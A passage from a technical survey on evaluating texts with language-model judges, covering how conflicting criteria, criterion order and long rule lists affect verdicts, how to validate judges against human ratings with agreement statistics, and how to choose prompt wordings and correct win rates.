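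The format of the results also mattered when reasoning was off. Qwen3 8B wrongly chose a winner in 79% of its verdicts on conflicts when the results were words, 28% when they were signed numbers, and 8% when they were rows of a table. The other two judges also made the fewest such mistakes with the table. Changing the format takes much less compute than turning on reasoning, which lengthened the longest answers from 16 or 17 tokens to between 293 and 1,511.

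These figures measure how well a judge applies a stated rule to results it has been given. With real responses, it must also work out the results. On 200 conflicts, each judged in both orders, Qwen3 8B chose a winner in 84 of 400 verdicts, even when it reasoned and was given the rule. The larger and newer Qwen3.8 27B did so in 31, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol in none.

When the prompt left the trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner in 176 of those 400 cases. It also listed which response was better on each criterion, and in all 176 cases the list showed that the criteria conflicted. In 119 of these cases (29.8% of the 400), it gave no premise, such as "correctness matters more here", to explain how it had resolved the conflict.

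The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, and 52 of the 119 answers contained only the list and the verdict. Requiring the judge to name the deciding priority might fix many of these omissions, although Pan and colleagues didn't test this. The comparison with the explicit rule is also limited because the prompt that contained the rule asked for only a verdict, so the instructions and the answer format changed together.

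GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner more often when the advantages were more lopsided. It did so in 5% of cases with one advantage on each side, 66% with two against one, 83% with three against one, and 96% with four against one. When it chose a winner on an uneven split, it always chose the response with more advantages. Its unstated rule was therefore much like that of the weaker judges, but it handled even splits more sensibly, usually declining to choose a winner.

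A judge that applies the rule correctly can still disagree with people, because human raters in the MultiPref collection often scored the same criteria differently. A better judge can follow the user's priorities more accurately, but only if the list includes them.

### The order of the criteria

Reordering a list of criteria sometimes changes a verdict, even when the criteria are equally important. In a pairwise part of TradeoffBench, Pan and colleagues reversed the order of the five criteria in the ordinary prompt. After subtracting the changes that occurred when they repeated an identical prompt, they found that this reversed 8% to 17% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Swapping the two responses had a larger effect for all six judges, reversing 22% to 65%. The effect of criterion order was larger than the average loss from paraphrasing in JudgeSense, but this comparison is only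 a rough guide because the judges and texts differ.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) examines how the order of criteria affects scores in pointwise judging. Six open-weight judges scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four, with all the criteria for a text in one prompt. The researchers rotated the list so that each criterion appeared equally often in every position. A criterion's score depended on its position in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and the largest difference was 0.80.

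A gap that large makes it hard to compare scores from prompts that use different orders. Using the same order for every text avoids that problem, but the order can still change a verdict by giving one criterion more weight. This may have happened in TradeoffBench.

Averaging over different orders helped some judges. Xu and colleagues found that it clearly improved the correlation with human ratings in 6 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with repeating one fixed order the same number of times. The largest improvement, from 0.20 to 0.29, was for GPT-OSS 20B on stories. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Part of the benefit may come from averaging different answers, as it probably did when Subasic and colleagues averaged over paraphrases.

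The order in which the possible scores are listed also matters in pointwise judging. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt twice, first with the scores always listed from 1 to 5 and then by averaging the results over ten different orders. The top response differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. Telling the judges to ignore the order barely changed the bias. A pairwise prompt that asks only for "A" or "B" has no list of scores.

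### One rule among many

Judges can also apply a criterion differently when it is part of a longer list. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 57 rules for chatbot responses, adapted from an OpenAI document on how its models should behave. The judge read one response, rather than comparing two, and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether it violated the rules.

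In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot says it generally is, gives a dose and adds that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the answer against only the rule on giving regulated advice, but found none when it checked all 57 rules together.

The judges were usually more lenient when they had the full list. Each judge found violations at significantly different rates under the two methods for 65% to 79% of the rules, and almost all of these rates were lower with the full list. Some of the largest differences were for style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative". But all six judges also found fewer violations of a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given.

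Liao and colleagues also compared judging a whole set of rules at once with checking each rule separately. Breaking one rule should count as breaking the set, so the two methods should agree. They disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the 500 test cases when there were two rules, and on 40% to 80% when there were 57.

That increase could occur even if judges don't become more lenient as the list grows, because separate checks produce more false alarms when there are more of them. Suppose a response violates no rule and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation. The chance of at least one false alarm is 4% with two rules and 1 − 0.98^57, or about 68%, with 57. The results for individual rules are better evidence of leniency, because they don't depend on combining dozens of checks.

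More lenient verdicts aren't necessarily less accurate. There were no correct answers to compare them with, and rules can qualify one another. A judge given only "Be concise and conversational" may penalize a long answer, while a judge also given "Be thorough but efficient" may accept it. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS 120B judged that this advice encouraged illegal behavior when it checked only the rule about illegal behavior, but that it encouraged safe behavior when it checked all the rules. Either verdict is defensible, though it would have been better to advise both people not to drive.

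The judges could combine their findings correctly, since when they had to assess each rule and then give an overall verdict in the same answer, the verdict almost always matched the assessments. Their disagreement with the separate checks came from how they assessed the individual rules. This may explain why requiring an assessment of every rule wasn't a reliable fix. Compared with asking only for an overall verdict, it reduced the disagreement for three judges and increased it for two.

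Two other methods worked better, though Liao and colleagues tested them mainly on Gemma 4 31B:

- **Training the judge:** They rewarded Gemma for overall verdicts that matched its separate checks. Disagreement fell from 71% to 38% on new cases, and only 3.7% of its assessments of individual rules changed.
- **Rewriting the rules:** They used a program to revise the rules and make them less ambiguous. The two best versions removed the disagreement in 18% and 21% of cases and introduced it in 4%. Both versions specified which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

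Priorities don't help every judge, however. When the researchers instead added the ranking from OpenAI's original document, disagreement fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't change significantly for the sixth.

In a pairwise comparison, a judge with a long list of rules might overlook a small violation in one text and treat the two texts as equal on that rule. The experiment doesn't show how often this would change the winner.

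### Separate questions or one joint question

Several results support asking about each criterion in a separate prompt. This removes any effect of the order of the criteria, and it helped in the studies by Sunkavalli and by Wettig and colleagues. Liao and colleagues cite RubricEval, a 2026 test of how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions, in which judges were more accurate with separate prompts. Most of this evidence comes from models scoring one text at a time rather than choosing between two.

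However, comparing two texts on five criteria in both orders takes ten calls with separate prompts and only two with a joint prompt. Separate prompts also deprive the judge of the context that the other criteria provide. When asked only about conciseness, it may favor a text that is short because it leaves out half the answer. Including the other criteria as background while asking for a verdict on only one might help, but it could also bring back the leniency that Liao and colleagues found.

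A cheaper option is to ask about all the criteria in one prompt and have a program work out the overall verdict. Pan and colleagues compared this with asking the judge for the overall verdict as well. They measured how often the criterion results matched a human rater's, counting each type of result equally. For GPT-6.1-sol, the figures were 52.2% without the overall verdict and 51.7% with it. For Qwen3.8 27B, they were 50.5% and 50.7%. These differences are well within the margin of error, so leaving out the overall question had no clear effect on the criterion results.

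The program's advantage is that it always applies the stated rule. In a test on 700 pairs, each judged in both orders, it corrected seven of Qwen3 8B's 1,399 usable verdicts and none of Qwen3.8 27B's. Both judges reasoned before answering and had the rule in the prompt, so there was little to correct. A program would be more useful with judges that don't reason before answering, or when the user wants to try several weightings without collecting new verdicts.

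The rule also determines how much a wrong answer affects the result. Suppose one text is better on all five criteria, and the judge gets each comparison right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the rule requires dominance, the text wins only when all five answers are right, which happens 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the rule is to choose the text that wins on most criteria, it wins 99% of the time. Counting wins therefore reduces noise well when the user considers the criteria equally important. For a user who cares mostly about correctness, it would make the judge's choices more stable but could still pick the wrong text.

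## Checking verdicts against human ratings

A judge can give the same verdict every time, whichever text comes first and however the criterion is paraphrased, and still pick the text that most people consider worse. Researchers check for this with a validation set, a collection of pairs that people have also judged. The same judge can look excellent on one set and mediocre on another, depending on how the pairs were chosen, who rated them and what the raters were asked.

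### Building a validation set

Ideally, the judge is given the same question as the human raters. *Pair Difficulty Matters* did this with 200 school reading passages from CLEAR, a collection in which teachers had already compared passages two at a time. It reused the teachers' instructions to ask the judge which text is easier for students.

The study also uses 200 tenth-grade essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. Human raters had scored each essay on its own from 1 to 6, so there was no pairwise question to reuse. Instead, the researchers asked the judges which of two essays was better overall by the marking criteria, such as a clear point of view, evidence from the source article and control of grammar.

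Recasting scores as a comparison changes the task a little, because raters could give two essays the same score but the judges had to pick one. The raters' scores were tied in 28% of the pairs. A tie may hide a real difference too small for a six-point scale, so it is unclear whether the judge picked correctly in those pairs. When the researchers left them out, all six judges' rankings moved closer to the human ranking.

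Raters also need to work independently. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two experts looked for errors using the exact prompt given to the judge, without seeing each other's answers or the judge's. The paper's strictest human reference counts an error only if both experts flagged it, which avoids false alarms but misses real errors. If each expert independently notices 80% of the real errors, both notice only 64%, so a judge that found every real error would seem to raise false alarms on the other 36%.

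For their preference task, Bellibatlu and colleagues kept only comparisons with at least two human votes and a clear majority. For relevance, they paired passages that human assessors had graded fully relevant with ones the assessors had rejected, and left out the partly relevant ones. These rules make the human labels more trustworthy but remove many of the pairs that are hardest to judge.

### Measuring agreement

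Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human raters choose the same text. Choosing at random would produce agreement on about half the pairs, so a score of 80% is less impressive than it sounds.

Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Subasic and colleagues used to compare wordings, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pairs on which the two actually agree, and p_e is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. If the judge and the raters each choose text A half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 80% then gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

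The correction matters more when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the better text comes first in 90 of 100 pairs and the judge also picks the first text 90 times. The judge and the human ratings would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. If they agree on only 80%, kappa is −0.11, and the judge must have missed all ten pairs in which the second text was better.

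Putting the two texts in random order prevents this problem. RewardBench, a widely used test set, originally listed every preferred response first, so Norman and colleagues randomized the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro then agreed with the labels on 95.6% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.90. That is close to the 0.91 that the same agreement rate would give if both answers were equally common.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human votes on which is better, the same judge's agreement with the votes was 84.9%. By the same calculation, kappa should be about 0.70, but it was 0.51. The judge's handling of ties probably explains part of the difference between the percentage and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute all of it to correcting for chance. Their percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

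Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose people rank four texts A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four texts make six pairs, and only B and C are reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Several studies instead report Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range, but a text lowers the score more the further it is from its place in the human ranking.

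Pointwise scores need to be checked with more than one statistic. *BenGER* (2026), which covers grading answers to German law problems, explains why it reports several. A judge that always grades two points too low would correlate perfectly with human graders, and only the average size of its errors would reveal the problem. A judge can also correlate well with human graders overall but disagree with them about who passes, which kappa can detect. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but nine of those 36 failed a test based on kappa.

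### Close pairs and distant pairs

A judge that always chose the text with the higher human rating would still often disagree with individual human verdicts on close pairs. Suppose human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If one text is rated 0.2 above the other, people would choose it 55% of the time, so the judge would agree with a single human verdict only that often. With a gap of 3, it would agree 95% of the time, and on a set with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, 75%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without some indication of how far apart the texts were rated.

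Mistakes on distant pairs also do more damage to a ranking. Reversing two neighbors barely changes it, but preferring one of the worst texts to one of the best moves both far from their correct places. *Pair Difficulty Matters* shows this with simulated judges that all matched the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings than those that erred mostly on close ones.

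The study then tested six real judges, all small models. The table shows the results for the reading passages. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps between the teachers' ratings, and "distant" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | Same choice after swapping, close pairs | Same choice after swapping, distant pairs | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
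| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

The middle columns show how often a judge made the same choice after the order of the texts changed, not how often it agreed with the teachers. Across both collections, judges that were more consistent on distant pairs also tended to rank the texts more accurately (last column), with a rank correlation of 0.90. For consistency on close pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance with only 12 combinations of judge and collection.

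In the extreme case, Gemma 3 4B reversed its choice on 91% of close pairs, but it ranked texts almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which reversed 28%. A judge that is inconsistent on close pairs can still separate good texts from bad ones, though it can't order the texts in the middle of the list.

The essays show the same pattern less clearly. Rank correlations with the human scores were between 0.67 and 0.74, and all six judges were again more consistent on distant pairs. The lower correlations don't prove that rewording the criteria made the judges worse, because the essays and raters also differed, and scores from 1 to 6 are coarser than a ranking built from comparisons.

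How much close pairs matter depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone removing the worst tenth of a collection can mostly ignore them. But when the task is to choose a winner from five finalists, nearly all the pairs are close, so you would learn almost nothing from high agreement with human ratings on distant pairs.

### Why clear-cut pairs flatter every wording

To test their four prompts, Wettig and colleagues collected 40 texts that clearly had the quality and 40 that clearly lacked it for each criterion, which makes 1,600 pairs per criterion. GPT-3.5's choices matched the researchers' on 97.6% of pairs for writing style, 91.9% for facts and trivia, 98.2% for educational value and 98.5% for required expertise.

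These percentages confirm that the prompts worked at a basic level, but the pairs were very easy. The texts with good style included Shakespeare, famous speeches and Supreme Court decisions, and those with bad style included spam and online product reviews. The 1,600 pairs also reuse the same 80 texts, so a single misjudged text could cause up to 40 errors. The paper contradicts itself about whether the researchers used these texts to refine the prompts, so it is unclear whether the test was independent of the prompts.

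Nearly any sensible wording would do well on easy pairs. Suppose a poor wording lowers the better text's Bradley–Terry score by 1 point. If that text was ahead by 4 points, its chance of winning falls from 98% to 95%. If it was ahead by 0.5, its chance falls from 62% to 38%, so the worse text becomes more likely to win. On the easy pairs, the good and poor wordings would differ by only 3 percentage points, which a small test might not detect.

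A judge that ignores the criterion can also do well on clear-cut pairs. Shakespeare beats spam on style, but also on overall quality and on most other things a prompt might ask about. A better test includes pairs on which the criteria conflict. The set for facts had some such pairs, since novels and poems were among the texts that should lose, and agreement was lowest there. But the set for expertise also had well-written texts that should lose, such as children's books and nursery rhymes, and agreement was highest there.

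In one test with finer distinctions, Wettig and colleagues ranked ten texts by writing style, from the opening of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel down through a news article, a restaurant review and a child's story to a string of random characters. GPT-3.5's judgments matched this ranking more closely when it compared the texts in pairs (tau of 0.79) than when it scored each one from 1 to 10 (tau of 0.61).

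Ten texts make 45 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.79 means that about 5 pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.61 means about 9. Scores from 1 to 10 often produce ties, so some of those 9 may have been tied instead of reversed. The advantage of comparison is therefore about four pairs, on one criterion, against one ranking that the researchers had agreed on among themselves. This suggests that GPT-3.5 compared texts better than it scored them, but the result may not hold for other judges or criteria.

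### Lawyers who compare and lawyers who score

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of pairwise comparison against scoring. In it, 51 practicing lawyers evaluated AI-written answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favor. For each task, the lawyer either compared the answers in pairs or scored each one with a detailed rubric that legal experts had written for that task.

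No independent standard of quality existed for these answers, so the researchers created one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", by varying its instructions on qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. They then measured how well each method recovered the intended order. They deliberately made this test harder than it could have been. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs, while some other ways of creating the levels led a model judge to choose the intended winner up to 90% of the time.

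| Measure | Comparing pairs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Single evaluations that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row is so high, even though single comparisons were right only two-thirds of the time, because it combines all the lawyers' evaluations of a task. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If every comparison had an independent 67% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. With only three levels, that is enough to rank them all correctly for most tasks.

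The rubrics did poorly partly because they often gave both answers the same number of points. This happened in about three-quarters of comparisons between levels on a single criterion. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from the ones the researchers varied. A rubric that checks whether an answer mentions a particular deadline won't detect that one answer reasons about the deadline more carefully. So the result is evidence against using these rubrics for this purpose, but only weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

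Length further complicates the comparison, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to make it the longer one, then had returning lawyers judge 300 of these comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers. Removing that share would lower the 66.9% in the table to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But some of the extra length was analysis that made an answer better, and longer answers may also have earned more rubric points.

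All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. The average correlation between GPT-5.4's rankings and the lawyers' was 0.38 when both compared answers and 0.20 when both used rubrics. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.61 and 0.24.

The rubrics subtract points for faults such as irrelevant material. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more points for their strengths but also deducted more for faults, so the two effects canceled out. Ignoring the deductions greatly improved its rankings but made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. This problem was visible only in the rubric's separate entries, not in the total score, so someone who needs to know why one text beat another has a reason to keep the rubric even where comparison ranks texts better.

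### When the raters disagree

Human raters disagree with each other, so a judge can't be expected to match them 100% of the time. In the legal study, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices only 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers. A judge that matched lawyers 66% of the time would agree with them about as often as another lawyer does.

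Many papers therefore report how often people agree with one another as well as how often the judge agrees with them. A typical example is *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the judge checks chatbot responses for violations of a rubric. The judge agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The human figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is 6 or 7 points, far more than the 2.2-point difference between the two rates.

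Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another can favor the judge if researchers combine the human ratings first. Suppose three raters each pick the better text 70% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree on 58% of pairs of texts, and the majority of the three is right on 78%. A judge with the same accuracy, also independent, would agree with that majority on 61%. It would seem to agree with people more often than they agree with one another, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

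He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in evaluations of software texts. Six people had rated how well short descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several raters and graded scales. On the 200 descriptions that the raters disagreed about most, alpha was 0.40 among the raters and 0.63 between GPT-4 and their median rating.

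GPT-4's large apparent lead over the humans shrank when the researchers compared each rater with the median of the other five. The human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference could have been chance. Over all 400 descriptions, the human baseline calculated this way was 0.78, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64. These judges scored single texts, so the figures don't carry over to pairs, but the bias in the initial comparison does.

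Selecting disputed items causes a second distortion. The items are chosen because the human raters disagreed on them, which lowers the raters' agreement with each other. The judge had no part in the selection, so its agreement with the raters falls less. He and colleagues tested this on code summaries by putting a human rater in the judge's place and counting a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. On those summaries, the human's apparent lead over the other raters was even larger than GPT-4 Turbo's.

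The method of combining experts' ratings can also change the measured agreement substantially. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%. In one of them, the same verdicts matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts disagree, it is easy for a judge to match at least one of them, because almost any answer will have some expert's support.

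Combining ratings also assumes that disagreement is mostly noise. Pan and colleagues, whose TradeoffBench tests how judges handle conflicting criteria, examined this assumption using only human ratings. In the MultiPref collection, four people compared each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and chose an overall winner. The researchers predicted each person's overall choice with the dominance rule described earlier, which picks a response if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

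When the rule used the person's own ratings on the three criteria, it predicted the wrong overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When it used the average of the other three people's ratings, it was wrong in 780 of the same cases, or 28.8%. The rule and the overall choices stayed the same, so the entire increase came from changing whose ratings were used. Using just one other person's ratings increased the errors by about as much, so averaging wasn't the cause.

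Even a judge that perfectly predicted the other raters' average and applied the rule without error would therefore contradict the person it was meant to represent in more than a quarter of these cases. The 0.6% figure may be too favorable, though, because the halo effect could lead people to rate the criteria to match their overall choice.

The ratings in a validation set should come from the people whose judgment the ranking is supposed to reflect. The set should include each person's ratings so that others can see how much the raters disagreed. The results above don't mean that every user needs a personal judge, since an editor choosing articles for a broad audience may reasonably want the average opinion.

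Even when raters agree, they may share a habit that the user doesn't want to copy. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the people who voted on MT-Bench chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. A program that always picked the longer response would therefore agree with them about 70% of the time. The longer responses may often have been better, so this figure doesn't prove that the voters were biased. But a judge must clearly exceed 70% agreement, and its results on the other 30% of comparisons would show whether it does more than reward length.

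### Readers' taste as the target

Many websites already record what their readers like, so popularity is a cheap alternative to recruiting raters. *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, a 2026 post by the blogger philosophybear, tested Claude models on 57 entries to a review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers rate the entries. The models saw two essays at a time and scored each from 0 to 10 for quality. Each essay appeared in ten pairs, five times in each position, and its final score was the average.

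The combined ranking from Claude Haiku and Claude Opus had an estimated rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five contest finalists in the sample were also in the models' top five. The correlation is an estimate because the exact order was unknown for many entries, including 20 essays known only to have finished below all the others. The sample also mixed finalists with randomly chosen entries from outside the top 50, so some pairs were fairly far apart in the ranking.

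Comparing the models with readers also exposed damaged files in the data. After the first run, philosophybear asked Opus to defend a surprisingly low score and found that the file contained four essays joined together. Fourteen files were damaged in some way. Philosophybear repaired most of them and had them judged again, and dropped two that turned up later. Reading the worst disagreements between a judge and its raters is a useful way to find such errors.

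A second prompt asked Opus to predict how the contest's readers would vote rather than judge quality. The correlation rose to 0.82, but the improvement over Opus's quality scores was uncertain (p ≈ 0.1). The new prompt also made the model write an assessment of each essay before scoring it. The change of criterion, the extra reasoning or chance could each explain the higher correlation.

The two prompts use different criteria, and a reader vote can validate only the second. One finalist, an essay on early clinical trials, came 19th in the models' quality ranking. The author speculates that it did well in the contest because many of the blog's readers have a medical background. If so, the essay's lower place in the quality ranking may be correct, even though it counts as an error in the comparison with readers.

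Asking a model to predict an audience's preferences can also lead it to rely on stereotypes about that audience. The second prompt's scores correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an essay's content was, while neither the readers' actual ranking nor the quality prompt's scores showed this relationship. The finding is tentative because there were 57 essays and many such comparisons, but it illustrates how a judge could predict votes better overall and still treat some writers unfairly.

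A second trial that year used Claude Opus 4.6 to rank posts from a month-long writing residency, eight at a time, and converted the rankings into Bradley–Terry ratings. The instructions were to rank the posts by quality, but also to predict the taste of a particular online community and to consider whether the author should keep writing in the same way. These criteria can conflict, since a good post on an unpopular subject would do well on quality but badly on the community's taste.

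That trial had no reader ratings to compare with the ranking. The organizers instead estimated the ranking's stability by repeatedly resampling the comparisons. The post in 19th place stayed in the top 20 in 90% of the resamples, while the post in 20th place did in only 22%. Resampling is a good way to identify uncertain positions, but a ranking that no reader would agree with could be just as stable.

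### A proxy needs two sets of ratings

As described earlier, a proxy criterion such as density of facts can fail because the judge doesn't recognize which text is denser or because the denser text isn't the better one. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ratings of density can reveal only the first problem. If the verdicts are compared with ratings of overall quality instead, either problem can show up, but the comparison doesn't reveal which one it is.

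Suppose the text people judge denser is also the one they judge better in 70% of pairs, and a model asked to judge density matches the human density verdicts on 92% of pairs. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to quality, it will match the human quality verdicts on 0.92 × 0.70 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 67% of pairs. Even a model that matched every human density verdict would reach only 70%. Most of the disagreement comes from using density as a proxy for quality, so a stronger model or a clearer definition of density would help little.

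Suppose another judge ignores the question and picks the text it considers better, and its picks match the human quality verdicts 95% of the time. By the same calculation, they match the density verdicts 68% of the time.

| Judge, when asked which text is denser | Agreement with people on density | Agreement with people on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the criterion | 92% | 67% |
| Picks the better text instead | 68% | 95% |

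The second judge isn't measuring density, and its apparent success would disappear if the user needed dense texts. Someone with only quality ratings would prefer that judge and might conclude that density is an excellent proxy for quality. Comparing the two columns reveals the problem, but only if the set includes pairs on which density and quality conflict. On clear-cut pairs where the denser text is also the better one, both judges would score close to 100% in both columns.

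The two sets of ratings should come from the same people where possible. If one group rates density and another rates quality, differences between the groups, which the MultiPref audit suggests can be large, will look like differences between the criteria. If one person answers both questions at once, the halo effect can make the answers too similar. Asking the two questions on separate occasions, and repeating some of them, would help to separate these effects.

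None of the studies above has human ratings of both a proxy and overall quality. Wettig and colleagues had labels for density, educational value and difficulty, but none for overall quality, so their 91.9% agreement on facts doesn't show whether readers prefer texts with more facts. The review contest had only the readers' overall ratings. *Pair Difficulty Matters* has teachers' ratings of how easy passages are, but notes that even these are a stand-in, because teachers' opinions can differ from how well students understand a text.

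## Using human labels to choose a wording and correct its errors

Human labels can show which wording brings a judge's verdicts closest to people's. They can also show how often the judge errs in each direction with a given wording, and these error rates can be used to correct an average such as a win rate. Both uses take more labels than one might expect.

### Comparing wordings on the same pairs

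The simplest way to compare wordings is to run the judge with each one on the same labeled pairs and count how often it matches the human choice. When two wordings produce the same verdict on a pair, both are right or both are wrong, so only pairs with different verdicts affect the comparison. Suppose the judge matches the human choice on 80% of pairs with the first wording and 84% with the second, and the verdicts differ on 10% of pairs. Then the second wording must be right and the first wrong on 7% of pairs, and the reverse is true on 3%.

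Let d be the share of pairs with different verdicts and δ the true difference in agreement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

pairs. In the example, that is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.04², or about 490. If the difference were 2 points instead of 4, it would take almost 2,000. The 130 pairs in the JudgeSense preference task would be enough to detect a difference of about 8 points. A small set can therefore expose a bad wording, but it can't put several good ones in order.

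A team that only wants to know which wording is better can run both on all 490 unlabeled pairs and ask people to label only the 49 or so where the verdicts differ. Those labels can't show how accurate either wording is overall, because the pairs are unusually hard.

### Testing the winner on new pairs

The more wordings one tries, the more likely the best score is partly luck. Suppose ten wordings all agree with people 80% of the time in the long run, and any two differ on 10% of pairs. The highest of the ten scores on a set of 100 labeled pairs would average about 83%. The winning wording would still average only 80% on new pairs.

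Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures it with MIPROv2, a program that tries many instructions for a task and keeps the one with the best score. On a question-classification task, when the program chose using a small set of examples, its reported improvement was 5.5 points higher than its improvement on new examples. With a larger set, the gap was 0.7 points, and the improvement on new examples rose from 5.8 points to 11.4. The paper tested instructions for doing a task rather than criteria for a judge, but choosing a criterion by its score carries the same risk.

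Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend exploring prompts, selecting one, and then evaluating it, as separate steps. They also advise setting a target level of agreement in advance, so that it is clear when to stop adjusting the prompt. With 600 labeled pairs, for example, one could use 400 to choose a wording and 200 to test it. If the model's choices with that wording matched the human labels on 80% of the 200 test pairs, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

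The two sets should contain different texts, not just different pairs. If each text appears in many pairs, as in the test by Wettig and colleagues, a random split of the pairs would put nearly every text in both sets. When there are too few labels for one split, an evaluator can split them many times and combine the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests a method of this kind, which had an average error below 0.1 percentage points.

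### Searching for a wording without labels

In *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to choose a wording without human labels. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase a judge prompt and tried the versions on Llama 3 8B. Some wordings made the judge answer "A" much more often than "B". If the texts are in random order, a good judge should choose each letter about half the time. The closer a wording came to an even split, the better the judge's verdicts matched human ratings.

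The ZEPO method searches for a prompt wording that splits the judge's choices evenly. A language model paraphrases the current prompt, the judge tries each version on unlabeled pairs, and the program keeps the version with the most even split. The process then repeats from that version. Across two collections of summaries, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama 3 8B.

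Part of this improvement probably came from reducing position bias, which averaging over both orders does more directly. On one of the collections, Llama's correlation was 0.48 with the original prompt, 0.56 with ZEPO, 0.61 with averaging alone and 0.64 with both. Even after averaging, the correlation for coherence on the other collection ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the paraphrase.

An even split doesn't show that a criterion is good, because a judge that chooses at random or always picks the longer text would split its answers evenly too. The search also can't distinguish a prompt for choosing the better text from one for choosing the text with more facts, because both should produce an even split.

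*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), a later method, tunes the prompts that tell a model how to do a task, without using labels. A judge compares the results of two prompts at a time, and the program selects which prompts to compare next. The method does not revise the judge's criterion, so if the criterion is badly worded, it would favor prompts that suit that wording.

### Correcting a win rate

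A judge makes mistakes even with a well-chosen wording, and those mistakes may favor one side. Suppose the judge compares two AI systems' responses to many requests, and we want to know θ, the true share of requests for which people would prefer the first system's response. Let q1 be the rate at which the judge agrees with people when they prefer the first system's response, and q0 the rate when they prefer the second's.

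The judge chooses the first system correctly in a share θ × q1 of all pairs and mistakenly in a share (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The share it reports is therefore

p = θ q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + 1 − q0.

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

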